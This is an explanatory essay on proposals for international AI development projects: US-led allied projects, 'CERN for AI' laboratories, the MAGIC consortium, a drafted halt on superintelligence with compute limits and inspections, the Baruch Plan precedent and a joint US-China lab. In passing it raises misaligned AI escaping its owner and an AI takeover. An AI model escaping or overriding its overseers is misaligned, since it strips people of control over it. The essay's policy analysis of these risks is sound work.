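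Cost sharing also saves less than it seems if the project is larger. Suppose the United States could carry out a $1 trillion training programme alone. If MacAskill's project were three times as large and expensive, the American contribution would be about $1.7 trillion under the same assumptions as before. The United States would pay more in exchange for a larger lead.

An allied project might find it easier to recruit talented researchers, though the size of this benefit is uncertain. MacAskill thinks foreign researchers might hesitate to help a project that could leave their own countries powerless. Americans who distrust their president might also prefer an international employer and accept its security rules more willingly. Those rules could be severe. Belfield notes that staff in secure government facilities may have to work in windowless rooms without their own phones and accept inquiries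 into their finances and private lives. But American companies already employ many of these researchers, including Google DeepMind's in London, without giving the researchers' governments any control.

The supply of chips is a much better reason. ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that nobody else can yet replace, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture the most advanced chips. Japanese and South Korean companies are also part of the supply chain. An agreement could give the American-led project priority for chips, persuade ASML and TSMC to expand, and keep their products from countries that broke the rules. But Taiwan would not be among MacAskill's founders, so the founders would need a separate arrangement with the most important supplier.

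Belfield also expects that including allies would make the project less frightening to China. Washington could not easily plan a surprise attack with AI if it first had to persuade several governments and companies. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run would start and how much compute it would use. They could share some of that information with China without revealing how to build the model.

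### What the allies could threaten

The allies' main reason to join is that they would otherwise have little control over AGI and might receive few of its benefits. They also have reason to settle the terms in advance. The United Kingdom and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States excluded them from its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

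MacAskill suggests that the other democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. The coalition could offer its resources and, if necessary, threaten to withhold them. He lists many possible threats, some much more credible than others.

The allies could refuse to supply the United States with chips or the machines that make them. This would do real damage, but not immediately, because the United States would keep the chips it already had. Suppose it has 10 million advanced chips and expects another 10 million over the next year. A complete embargo would halve the compute available at the end of that year, but a three-month training run already under way could finish. The threat is therefore most useful years before AGI. An embargo would also hurt the allies' own companies, which would lose some of their best customers. Japan and South Korea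 also depend on American military protection.

Governments could more credibly threaten to close their markets to American AI, because they can do it by law and in stages. But their own businesses would lose access to the best models while competitors elsewhere kept it. A ban on citizens working for American AI projects would be harder to enforce, since a researcher who already lived in California could stay there.

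The allies could also start a rival project. MacAskill compares this to Airbus, which European countries created partly to prevent an American monopoly in airliners. Airbus now has most of the market, but getting there took decades. Belfield reports that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. That is €14 billion to €20 billion a year, well below the $37 billion a year that Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI alone. Belfield calls a project without the United States "very much a second-best alternative". In the 1960s, the Europeans dropped a similar threat against Intelsat because they lacked the technology.

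MacAskill's most extreme examples of threats are selling chip technology or model weights to China, attacking American data centres, and war. Close allies are very unlikely to do any of these things, because doing so would destroy the alliance that protects them. He admits that many of the threats seem unrealistic now, but argues that governments might behave differently if they expected AGI soon and feared losing all their power. He also thinks the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little under his plan.

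Expectations about AGI would also affect American leaders. If they thought AI was about as important as electricity, they might like to share the cost but would see no need for an unusual new institution. MacAskill thinks this case is more likely. If they expected superintelligence within a few years, they would give up more for a safe outcome, but they would also value sole control more.

Suppose American officials put the chance of a good outcome at 60 per cent alone and 75 per cent with allies. On expected value, sharing would be worthwhile if the United States kept more than 80 per cent of the gains, since 0.60 divided by 0.75 is 0.80. MacAskill would give it only 52 per cent of the shares. Officials might still accept if they thought that half of an enormous gain was nearly as good as all of it, or that a national project was much more dangerous than a joint one.

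### Bureaucracy, exclusion and China

More partners mean more meetings, more demands for contracts and more people who might leak secrets. MacAskill lists slow or incompetent decisions among the main disadvantages of an international project, and fears they could even lead to an AI takeover. To avoid this, he would give companies the engineering and the United States most of the decisions. This would probably help, but it would also limit what the allies could prevent. Intelsat had a similar structure and made its decisions without much trouble, though with far less at stake.

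Belfield recalls that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship. But Americans also spied for the Soviet Union, and the United States has since shared highly sensitive intelligence with its allies for decades. Belfield would have American security agencies protect the data centres, while MacAskill's plan needs equally good protection in several countries.

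Both designs leave out most of humanity. MacAskill's nine founding states have roughly 760 million people, about 9 per cent of the world's population. That is about twice the share of the United States, but more than 7 billion people live outside the founding states. MacAskill calls the arrangement unjust but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. Someone who thinks a world project is feasible has little reason to accept this compromise. His plan offers other countries shares and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty.

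China could respond to an allied project by racing harder, stealing the models or threatening force. MacAskill would invite China to buy shares, but the founders would have made the main rules without it. Belfield considers Chinese membership too dangerous and would instead offer it inspections and information about training runs. He admits that the partnership he proposes would prolong the restrictions that already keep China from buying or making the best chips.

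Including allies might therefore make China less afraid of a surprise attack, which would be harder to organise, but more afraid of the project's power, since it would be larger, with more money and tighter control of the chip supply. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether the partners reassure China before the project grows. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase, after the partnership has absorbed its competitors. Offering inspections earlier, perhaps during the pilot, would give China evidence of the partners' intentions while it still had less to fear.

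MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is desirable. In the notes to Forethought's newsletter version, he says he now thinks it more likely that AI's improvement of its own software will have a fairly modest effect. He also gives more weight to the possibility that companies will solve alignment because their customers want reliable products. Either outcome would reduce the need for a project with a monopoly on AGI. He still thinks a good design is worth preparing, because a sudden crisis might persuade governments to create such a project with little time to plan it.

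## Shared public laboratories and the "CERN for AI" proposals

Both allied designs leave most decisions to the US government. Governments could instead jointly own a laboratory, as European states have done in particle physics with CERN since 1954. People have proposed a "CERN for AI" since 2017, and their proposals range widely, from an institute that studies safety to a project that builds AGI.

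### How CERN came about

By the late 1940s, the accelerators that physicists needed cost more than any one European country wanted to spend, and many of the best researchers were leaving for the United States. In December 1949 the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed to a conference in Lausanne that several nations share a laboratory. The American physicist Isidor Rabi took up the idea and in June 1950 persuaded UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural organisation, to support regional laboratories. Eleven countries signed a provisional agreement in 1952, and the treaty establishing CERN, with twelve founding members, took effect in September 1954. CERN's first large accelerator started up in late 1959, ten years after the Lausanne conference.

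Seifert, in *all sounds good except when you look*, gives most of the credit to the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who had turned down a post in Chicago because the military secrecy there shocked him. Amaldi spent years winning over sceptics, including the British, who thought the money might be better spent elsewhere. Seifert also argues that Washington had strategic reasons to help, because a laboratory with accelerators but no reactors would tie West Germany to its neighbours and keep European physicists working on something other than bombs. He describes his essay as close to propaganda and says it rests partly on inference, so his account of American motives is less certain than the dates.

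CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. The annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs. New members commit for several years, which lets the laboratory plan machines that take decades to design, build and use.

Chatham House attributes much of CERN's appeal to its equipment, which is too expensive for its users to buy alone. CERN has also produced famous results, including the discovery of the Higgs boson and the invention of the World Wide Web, which it made free for anyone to use. Its politics also appeal to people who worry about a race in AI, because France and West Germany joined in founding it less than ten years after the Second World War.

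### Four projects with one name

At a United Nations summit in Geneva in 2017, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the first prominent call for a CERN for AI. TelecomTV's *Reality check* quotes him asking for "lots of people doing AI for the common good". He thought university laboratories were too small for the task and company laboratories too interested in quick results.

The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has since catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the name. They fall into four groups:

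- **A public counterweight to companies.** Marcus's original idea belongs here. So does CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*, in which a network of European researchers asks for publicly owned computing and research that any company could later build on.
- **An international safety institute.** It would test models and study how to control them. By 2023 Marcus, in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, was asking for a CERN for AI safety.
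- **A European bid for competitiveness.** Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed one in July 2024, as the Centre for Future Generations (2024), a Brussels think tank, recounts.
- **A joint frontier developer.** Countries and companies would build the most advanced models together.

The label "CERN for AI" could also mean one site, a network of sites or simply a fund, according to GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. GCSP mentions two projects that already use the comparison, though neither is a laboratory like CERN: the EU's investment programme InvestAI, and ICAIN, a Swiss-led network for computing and AI.

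A government could therefore endorse a CERN for AI without agreeing to much. A safety institute might need a few thousand chips and could publish most of its work, while a joint frontier developer would need hundreds of thousands and would have to keep its model weights secret.

### A European blueprint

The most detailed design is the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, published in 2025. The laboratory would develop "trustworthy general-purpose AI" and apply it to problems such as cybersecurity, new materials and power grid management. It wouldn't have to compete with the leading American companies at first, but it should be able to work at the frontier one day.

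Despite the name, the research structure comes mainly from ARPA, the American defence research agency. Programme directors would have to defend their plans for three months, then get large budgets and wide freedom to pursue risky ideas for five to seven years. The think tank would accept a success rate of perhaps 10 per cent if the successes were important enough. At least a quarter of the laboratory's computing and staff budget would go to basic research, such as understanding what happens inside a model, because the think tank expects quick commercial projects to crowd it out otherwise.

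Most programmes would fund researchers at universities and companies across Europe, which would let many member states share in the spending. Sensitive work would take place in a central facility with its own staff. For example, a team developing AI to defend computer networks might discover new ways to attack them, so it would work there with few outside partners.

The laboratory would publish its early models for anyone to use. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license their weights to approved companies. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models to itself and let customers use those models only over the internet. Publishing the early models could work against the aim of making Europe more competitive, because American and Chinese companies could use them too.

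A governing board of representatives from the member states would decide strategy, and the laboratory's managers would run it day to day. Two panels of independent experts would advise the board, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on when to train and release larger models. Companies could give advice but not vote. The founding members would be the EU countries, their close economic partners such as Norway, and the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could become partial members with access only to less sensitive work. The board could suspend or expel a member that passed on secret technology.

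The think tank believes an organisation founded by treaty would take too long to set up, so it prefers a Joint Undertaking, a form of public-private partnership that already exists in EU law. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys Europe's supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. But it recruited fewer specialists than planned, leaving it with only 36 staff in 2023. The new laboratory would therefore need permission to pay competitive salaries and hire from any country.

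The cost estimate of €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years comes from *CERN for AI*, an earlier report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues. About €25 billion of that would pay for data centres. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, asks for some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at no more than five sites. The think tank elsewhere puts the price of buying and connecting 5,000 of them at €400 million, or €80,000 each. At that price, 200,000 chips would cost about €16 billion, leaving about €9 billion of the data-centre budget for buildings, power and other equipment.

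AI chips last about four years. Replacing €16 billion worth of them at that rate would cost €4 billion a year, around three times CERN's annual budget. Yet the laboratory would be small by industry standards. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, about twice the laboratory's three-year budget. The think tank replies that the richest developer doesn't always win and cites DeepSeek, which did well with relatively few resources. But more efficient methods help everyone, including companies with far more chips.

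### What the European Union has paid for

InvestAI, which the Commission announced in February 2025, is meant to mobilise €200 billion for AI. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, €20 billion of this is for "gigafactories", or very large data centres. Private investors have pledged about €150 billion of the total, and the gigafactories also depend on companies and national governments for most of their funding.

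The EU and its member states have funded "AI factories", smaller computing centres that serve start-ups and universities. They had selected 19 by October 2025. According to the Centre for Future Generations, one factory can spend at most €400 million on compute. Even if all 19 spent that much, together they would have about 95,000 GB200 chips, while OpenAI was already building single clusters of more than 100,000 when the blueprint appeared. Chips spread across 19 sites are also much less useful for training one large model.

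The Commission has also started RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science. Its pilot began in November 2025 with €107 million, about 0.3 per cent of the lower estimate for the European laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE could grow into the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designs it boldly enough.

Other supporters of the idea want Europe to do more. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs, and that CERN owes its success to a binding treaty between governments. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who want a single centre with long-term public funding and warn against attaching CERN's name to scattered computing investments. As of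 the end of 2026, the EU has paid for computing and research grants but has not founded such a centre.

### Brundage's version

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, makes a much more ambitious proposal. He wants companies and countries to combine their frontier work in one civilian project, which would gradually become the world's leading developer. In 2014 he doubted the case for a secretive international effort. His own design is meant to be public, partly because he thinks secrecy would make other countries race harder.

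The partners would proceed in four steps:

1. They design secure chips and data centres and build them.
2. They do safety research together and agree on a plan for training more capable models.
3. They combine their computing power, engineers and technical secrets to build AI far beyond human level.
4. They share the results with the world, mostly as weaker versions of the best model.

The steps would overlap, but their order matters. If the partners shared their best ideas before securing their data centres, a thief could steal all of those ideas at once.

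Several competing companies could begin cooperating by putting data centres on one site and sharing the guards and the power supply, while keeping their chips separate. In the second step, each company's safety experts would try to find faults in the others' models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did briefly in 2025. Only the third step would require the companies to reveal how they train their models. Even then, Brundage suggests dividing the knowledge between teams so that one defector couldn't take all of it. He admits that too many internal secrets might make it hard for outsiders to trust the project.

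He wants to concentrate the technology while spreading out the power to decide how to use it. Higher-stakes decisions would need approval from more people. Some votes might go to citizens chosen at random, since a country with a secret project of its own could use its vote to delay everyone else.

Brundage gives companies two main reasons to join. If governments come to see the industry as reckless, they may regulate it severely or nationalise it, and a joint project could be the best alternative. The project could also bring in revenue. Nvidia, for example, might be able to sell chips with strong security features to countries that American export controls now exclude.

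The second reason is more persuasive for chipmakers and energy companies than for frontier developers, which would have to give their rivals their most valuable knowledge. Brundage leaves open how companies would make money from models they built together, and a company with public shareholders would want to know that before joining. The threat of nationalisation might persuade such a company to join, but only if it believed the threat. A developer could also take part in the first two steps, improve its security and leave before the third. Those steps would still have been worthwhile, since Brundage thinks governments and companies should secure their data centres whether or not they merge.

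He is least sure what to do about the military. CERN's example suggests keeping it out, but governments would then probably continue military projects elsewhere. He considers admitting defensive work instead. He also accepts that the project could turn into a huge and ineffective bureaucracy, and says its founders should plan in advance how to close it down.

### Hassabis and the last steps to AGI

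Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has spoken for years of a CERN for AGI, in which leading scientists from many countries would work together on the final steps toward AGI, slowly and with more attention to safety. In 2025 he described three institutions: a laboratory to do the research, an agency to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and a body like the United Nations to help decide how the world uses the results.

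Hassabis has not published a budget, a list of members or voting rules, so his proposal is harder to assess than Brundage's. It also depends on knowing when the last steps begin. The clause in OpenAI's charter about assisting a rival has the same difficulty, and a leading company has a reason to say that the moment has not yet come. The advantage of waiting is that companies would pay for most of the development and governments would take part only in the most dangerous stage, but by then the companies would have the most to lose by sharing.

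In January 2026 Hassabis said that a slowdown would be useless if one company, one country or even the whole West tried it alone. He said the world would at least have to agree on minimum standards, and admitted that international cooperation was difficult at the moment. In July he called for an American testing organisation, a much smaller step that Google could take without giving up its own models.

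### How well the comparison holds

CERN Courier attributes CERN's independence partly to a treaty that keeps it out of military technology and to letting scientists choose most of the projects. CERN also has strong policies on sharing what it develops. A laboratory that trained frontier models would have trouble copying any of these arrangements.

| | CERN | A frontier AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
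| Equipment | Accelerators that no company wants to buy | Data centres that companies are already building |
| What a thief could use | Very little | Model weights, on any sufficiently large computer |
| Military value | Low | High, for example in cyberattacks |
| Rival employers | Mainly universities and other laboratories | Companies that pay in valuable shares |
| Time to build | Decades for a large machine | Months for a new model |

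Governments pay for colliders because nobody else will. That reason doesn't apply to frontier training, on which investors are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars. The case for public money is better for research in which companies invest too little, such as research into how models work. Companies may underinvest because they can't sell the results or because the results would help their competitors as much as themselves. University researchers mostly study models that are somewhat behind the frontier, and a public laboratory could give them larger ones and the computers to run them on. CERN is therefore a better template for a safety institute than for a joint frontier developer.

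The history supports the same conclusion. If Seifert is right, the United States supported CERN partly because CERN's research would not help anyone build a bomb. European governments found cooperation harder in nuclear energy, which had more commercial and military value. They founded Euratom in 1957 to develop it jointly, but the larger members continued to favour their own reactor programmes, and Euratom's research centre spent much of the 1960s in crisis.

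In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier studies CERN and concludes that an AI version is unlikely to work in practice. He prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses existing research and needs no large machines. Such a panel could tell governments what scientists know about AI risks, but it wouldn't give anyone the means to run experiments on a frontier model.

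The European blueprint avoids some of these problems by departing from CERN's model. It puts politicians on the board, guards sensitive work, seeks commercial revenue and does without a new treaty. These choices suit AI better, but they also mean that CERN's success is weak evidence that the new laboratory would succeed. Intelsat, which also had commercial aims, may be a closer precedent.

### A laboratory or an inspection agency

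Some advocates of international limits on AI consider a CERN for AI a distraction. They prefer an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. An AI agency might inspect large data centres and check that developers respect agreed limits.

They believe the world mainly lacks enforcement and political will, which more research would not supply. A new European laboratory is politically realistic, but they expect it to stay two or three generations behind the leading companies, which could ignore it. A project that absorbed those companies during a pause in development would do far more for safety, but they don't expect the companies to accept it. They therefore want governments to agree on forbidden uses and capabilities first and set up inspections afterwards. Nuclear controls developed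 in roughly this way, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the IAEA much of its present inspection work.

If a European laboratory did catch up, it might make the race more dangerous, since each additional team increases the danger in Bostrom's simple racing model. That would depend on whether the laboratory raced to release models, and its public funding would at least allow it to wait.

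The usual reply is that the world can have both a joint laboratory and an inspection agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats national regulation, inspection, a treaty and a joint project as parts of one system, in which participating countries get access to advanced chips. Hassabis also wants both institutions. CERN and the IAEA were founded within three years of each other, although they never had to compete for the same task.

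A laboratory could also help develop the technology inspectors would need to verify how a data centre was using its chips without learning its owner's secrets. That technology is immature. The Centre for Future Generations includes tamper-resistant hardware for this purpose among its possible research programmes. This partly answers the objection, because enforcement depends on research that companies have little reason to fund. The objection still holds if diplomats have time for only one new institution, or if governments use the laboratory as an excuse to put off binding rules.

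The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, describes how an international agency and a shared laboratory might work together. Only countries that accepted verifiable rules on safe computing could import large numbers of advanced chips. The agency would monitor these countries and supervise the release of models from the laboratory. The laboratory would concentrate frontier training in one facility, so inspectors would have to look for anyone who tried to do it elsewhere.

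## One exclusive project for the whole world

Even with a shared laboratory and an inspection agency, many developers would still be building advanced AI. Some researchers want to allow only one advanced AI project in the world. They reason that if any single project could cause a global catastrophe, it isn't enough for most projects to be careful.

Suppose five developers each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 23 per cent. If four of them merge and reduce their joint risk to 1 per cent, the total risk falls to about 6 per cent, nearly all of it from the developer that stayed out. If that developer then cuts corners to overtake the merged project and its own risk rises to 20 per cent, the total climbs back to about 21 per cent. A partial merger can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but only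 if the outsider doesn't respond by racing.

This reasoning assumes that the careful project couldn't protect everyone from the careless one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt that it could. Some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may take far fewer resources to carry out than to stop. And even where defenders can win eventually, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers may get capable AI before the defenders finish securing their systems.

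### The Multinational AGI Consortium

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe a single global developer that would be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collective.

Exclusivity means that nobody outside the project may train a model with more than a set amount of compute. Proponents think audits of finished models come too late, because a model might become dangerous during training. They point out that governments regulate biological weapons without building them first.

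Enforcement would start with the cloud companies, which supply most AI developers and already track the size of their customers' computing jobs. Each member state would order the cloud companies on its territory to refuse any training run above the limit, and members would check one another's enforcement. These orders would be least effective against a company such as Google, which owns its data centres and would have to police itself. Members would later keep a directory of advanced chips. They would also stop exports of chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The compute limit would have to fall as algorithms improved. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

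The focus on safety determines what the consortium may build. It would begin with models at the level of GPT-4, among the largest at the time, and look for designs that people can understand and keep within known limits. Its first goal would be a model no more capable than existing ones but provably safe. Only then could it build something slightly more capable. If it couldn't prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would probably be scientific tools like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and general-purpose systems would come later.

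Nobody can yet prove that a large general-purpose model is safe, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence for the safer designs they hope to find. The consortium might therefore spend many years without going beyond existing capabilities. Its research could also be dangerous. If the consortium learned to get the same performance from a smaller model, someone who stole the method could apply it to the largest models and make them much more powerful. The consortium would have to vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states.

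To protect that research, sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks. Staff would know only their own part of the work, accept monitoring of their private lives and risk prison for disclosing secrets. After leaving, they couldn't work on similar projects. The paper cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that large projects can keep secrets. The Manhattan Project did keep its secrets from the public, but not from Soviet spies.

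According to the summary of Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence 28*, an international project might need even stricter security, with almost complete isolation from the world, which is nearly infeasible. Isolation would make theft harder, but it would also make it harder for member governments to see what they were paying for. Scientists might accept such a life for a year or two, but probably not for the decades a project might need if it waits for proof of safety at every step.

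The fourth property, collective support, requires a treaty. The United States and China might champion it with a first group of countries, but every other country could join and receive a share of the results. The proposal would let all members take part in the moratorium but restrict who could work on the most advanced research. The paper does not assess political feasibility, although it suggests that national moratoriums in the United States and a few other countries could lead to the treaty.

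One of them, Andrea Miotti, now runs the campaign group ControlAI and has since concentrated on the ban. In a 2026 article for Persuasion, he calls for an international ban on superintelligence. He sees no technical solution that would keep people in control of it, and he does not propose a joint project to build it.

### Halting first and building later

The ban could start before the project. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have drafted an agreement under which states would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers (those who try to make AI pursue the goals people intend) would need years of demonstrated success and a consensus that their methods work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse, and there would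 have to be a cautious global project under international monitoring.

The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4 and a thousandth of the limit MacAskill proposed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be of little use for a large training run.

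A limit on compute alone would gradually lose its effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes about 243 times as much compute. They would therefore also ban research that leads toward superintelligence, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

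By one estimate, the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They could also offer them other jobs. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, did this for Soviet weapons scientists after the Cold War, to stop them from selling their knowledge.

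Halting first would give governments time to negotiate the project without a race going on. But if they never agreed, the halt would have no obvious end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* compares several possible conditions for relaxing such a halt, based on whether each would reflect the real danger, whether members could verify it, how much sovereignty it would leave them, and whether similar conditions have worked before.

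| Condition for relaxing the limits | Reflects the danger | Verifiable | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and preparedness have advanced | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents have occurred | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |

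If the halt could end only once a global project existed, governments could easily verify that this condition had been met. The project would let members spend more on safety without fear of being overtaken, but it wouldn't by itself make AI safe, and members would still have to decide when it could proceed. The condition would also give some states too much influence. If China had to join the project before the halt could end, it could prolong the halt by staying out.

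The paper therefore recommends a five-year agreement that wouldn't require states to complete a global project before resuming development, though they could still create one. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

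### The Baruch Plan

The closest historical attempt at an exclusive world project concerned nuclear energy. In March 1946, a group advising the US State Department, whose leading thinker was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and large reactors. Countries could still use radioactive materials for medicine and research.

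Oppenheimer and his colleagues didn't believe that inspections alone would work if countries could run their own enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, because inspectors would have to prove that someone was secretly using one for bombs. If only an international authority could run the plants, any national plant would be a violation. An exclusive AI project has the same advantage, because inspectors who found a very large training run elsewhere wouldn't need to know what the model was for.

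The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The United States would stop making atomic bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its knowledge, but only in stages, as the system of control came into operation. Baruch also insisted that punishment for violators be certain and that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it.

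Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons, and discuss controls afterwards. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union also expected countries friendly to the United States to outvote it. The Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

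In late December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Days before the vote, Soviet scientists had started their first reactor, and they tested a bomb in August 1949. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan.

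The dispute over who stops first could easily return. A halt that bound the United States and China from the same day would avoid part of it, but each could still claim that the halt favored the other. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* estimates that American models are about seven months ahead. China might object that it could no longer catch up through further training, while Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

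The veto would also be a problem. Under the draft agreement, inspecting a suspected secret site requires the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so each could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. Both would keep their own intelligence operations, which would partly compensate. Baruch refused to allow a veto over punishment and couldn't win Soviet support. The draft agreement might be easier to sign, but it offers less assurance that a violator would face consequences.

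In other ways the situation is different. Only one country had the bomb in 1946, whereas both the United States and China have advanced AI companies. Even the leading country has a selfish reason to stop, because a misaligned AI might escape from its owner, which an atomic bomb couldn't do. Disarmament would also be harder to verify, since inspectors can watch a bomb being dismantled but no country can prove that it has deleted every copy of a model's weights. The bomb had no private owners, but AI companies and their shareholders would lose a large part of their business and could object.

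The best chips are probably easier to control than uranium, because very few firms can make them, while many countries can mine uranium. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images.

### Cheating, stagnation and power

A country could sign the treaty and build a secret project anyway. Suppose the global project trains a model on 10 million chips in 90 days and a hidden site has 100,000 chips. The hidden site would need about 25 years to train the same model. But if algorithms continued to become three times as efficient each year, and the site had access to the improvements, it could train the model in 90 days after a little over four years. A global project that advanced quickly would be far ahead by then, but one that waited for proof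 of safety might not be, so a hidden project would be a greater risk the more cautious the global project was.

Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project, since it would need many researchers and chips. Their agreement would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. If the council approved an inspection, a country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. If leaders suspected that a secret project would succeed, they might have to choose between keeping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

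Without competitors, the global project might also make slow progress, even on safety. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably learn faster. They suggest that the consortium could be a group of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. However, several sites would be harder to guard than one.

People would die during the wait if advanced AI could have cured their diseases. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) treats this kind of loss as a decisive objection to giving up advanced AI. It argues that countries that reduce their nuclear arsenals can spend the money on something else, while countries that give up AI also lose its medical and economic benefits. Narrow AI for medicine, which the draft agreement permits, would provide some of those benefits but probably not all.

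How much delay is worthwhile depends on the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a quarter of these deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 150 million more deaths. If the delay completely removed a 10 per cent risk of human extinction, it would save an expected 800 million of the 8 billion people alive today. At a risk of 1 per cent, it would save an expected 80 million and do more harm than good. The deaths caused and the expected lives saved are equal at a risk of just under 2 per cent. Anyone who also counted future generations would accept a longer delay to remove a much smaller risk.

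A global project could also become stronger than any of the states that created it. Scher and colleagues respond to a similar worry about their proposed halt by arguing that the present course is worse, because it might leave one to ten people at a private company in control of superintelligence. This is a good reply if one company would otherwise win outright, but a weaker one if several projects would reach superintelligence at about the same time and limit one another's power.

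### With or without China

Belfield writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a joint project between the United States and China is "neither feasible nor desirable". His main reasons are frontier AI's military uses and the danger that spies would steal the models. These also weaken the comparison with CERN.

Forethought compares a coalition of democracies with a global project led by the United Nations. The coalition would be more feasible, make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and avoid deadlock in the Security Council. But it would have less legitimacy and be less likely to include China, whose exclusion could lead to a race or a war.

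People who want China in the project think nothing else would end the race. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up within about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, another country might catch up in a couple of years. China's participation would therefore provide more time than an American pause alone, but the two countries would still have to bring in or restrain everyone else.

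Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory that would combine a leading company from the United States with one from China, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leading country could let the other catch up immediately by sharing its model, but neither would trust the other to share its best one. A joint laboratory with the best researchers and the most compute would avoid this problem, because both governments would know that the model they received was the best in the world.

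The two countries would each adapt the shared model to their own values and political systems. They would also split the computing power for running it roughly equally, because a country with a ten-thousandth of its rival's computing power could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies.

This partly answers Belfield's worry about theft, because the laboratory is supposed to pass knowledge between the two countries. But the plan does nothing to stop a third country from stealing a model, and either partner could use what it learned at the laboratory to run a secret project at home. The plan relies on the laboratory staying ahead rather than on a ban. It would need the inspections and the moratorium from the other proposals to become an exclusive project.

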